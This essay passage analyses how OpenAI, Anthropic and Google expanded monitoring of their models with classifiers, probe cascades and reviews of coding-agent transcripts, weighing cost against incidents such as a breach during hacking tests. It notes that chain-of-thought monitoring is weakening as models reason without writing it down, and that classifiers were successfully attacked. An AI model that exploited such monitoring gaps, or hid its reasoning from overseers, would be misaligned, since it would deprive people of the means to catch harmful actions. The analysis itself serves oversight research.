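General safety laws are harder to connect to a particular check. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers cyberattacks and loss of control. Two months later, OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability without the monitoring that it now believes would have caught the breach. The new legal requirements were evidently not enough to make OpenAI extend that monitoring to the tests, though they may have affected how it responded afterward.

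OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves some practices to the company's older safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, which can go further than the law and better explains the August measures. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a Critical threshold, "irrespective of deployment plans." At the lower High threshold, it mainly restricts deployment. OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, so it had a reason under its own rules to protect systems that no customer would ever see.

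OpenAI later confirmed that rating. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the model in expert-led tests found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system and built working attacks that used them.

Anthropic introduced its first public classifiers for a similar reason. Its safety policy calls for stronger protections on models with more dangerous abilities. In May 2025, the company applied its third level of protection to Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model gave meaningful help with weapons of mass destruction. In both cases, the company's own rules gave it a reason to pay for more protection when it was uncertain about a model.

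But these rules leave a lot of discretion. OpenAI's policy calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. An internal group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Cost could easily influence what the leaders consider sufficient without appearing in any public explanation.

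### Two readings of the same decisions

| Decision | What came before it | Compute overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic puts classifiers on Opus 4, May 2025 | Doubt about whether the model had crossed a danger threshold | "Moderate" |
| Anthropic publishes its probe cascade, January 2026 | Successful attacks on the 2025 design, and a need to cut its cost | About 1% |
| OpenAI reviews its coding agents, March 2026 | A stated aim of establishing monitoring inside the company | Not published |
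| Fable 5 returns with a new classifier, July 2026 | The Amazon report and export controls | Not published |
| OpenAI announces its new monitoring, August 2026 | The Hugging Face breach and the Astra results | About 20% |

One reading is that the laboratories adopted these techniques because the cost fell. Anthropic had an impractical prototype, made it affordable, deployed it and then made it much cheaper. OpenAI could review its coding agents in March 2026 because it had a capable reasoning model that was cheap enough to run on nearly everything they did, and it could extend the reviews to training runs because probes could do the first screening. On this view, the incidents affected only when the techniques were adopted. A breach in 2023 would have led to new rules and more staff, but no company could have responded by having a strong reasoning model read millions of transcripts, because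 no such model existed.

The other reading is that laboratories expanded coverage in response to incidents and obligations, regardless of cost. OpenAI could have monitored its evaluations before July but didn't. After the breach, it accepted a 20% overhead and a two-week pause during a chip shortage. Anthropic introduced classifiers when its policy required them, months before they became cheap, and added another when it needed to restore access to Fable.

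The second reading explains the timing better, and the first explains the designs. Every system in wide use at these three companies either keeps the most expensive model away from most of the traffic or reuses work the guarded model has already done. If the companies didn't care about compute, OpenAI would have no reason to put probes in front of its reviewer, and Google would have less reason to prefer a probe to Flash. The March system is a partial exception, since OpenAI's strongest model read almost everything, but only for a limited group of internal users.

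If price had decided the timing, companies would have extended their checks steadily as inference got cheaper, even in months without a public disaster, and each new system would have had low overhead when they introduced it. The March 2026 review of coding agents comes closest to this pattern, because OpenAI didn't present it as a response to such a disaster. But it is only one case, and OpenAI's decision could also reflect how much its staff had started to rely on coding agents.

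Falling token prices may also help monitoring less in the future than they do now. InfoQ reports that Astra's chain of thought (CoT) is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. In TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a similar warning: "Our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing." Models are getting better at solving problems without writing down how, and paying another model to read more text can't recover reasoning that was never written.

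Probes might recover some of it, since they read the model's activations. But Henry cites a December 2025 assessment in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most existing techniques for understanding a model's internals work poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length, the kind OpenAI now has to monitor.
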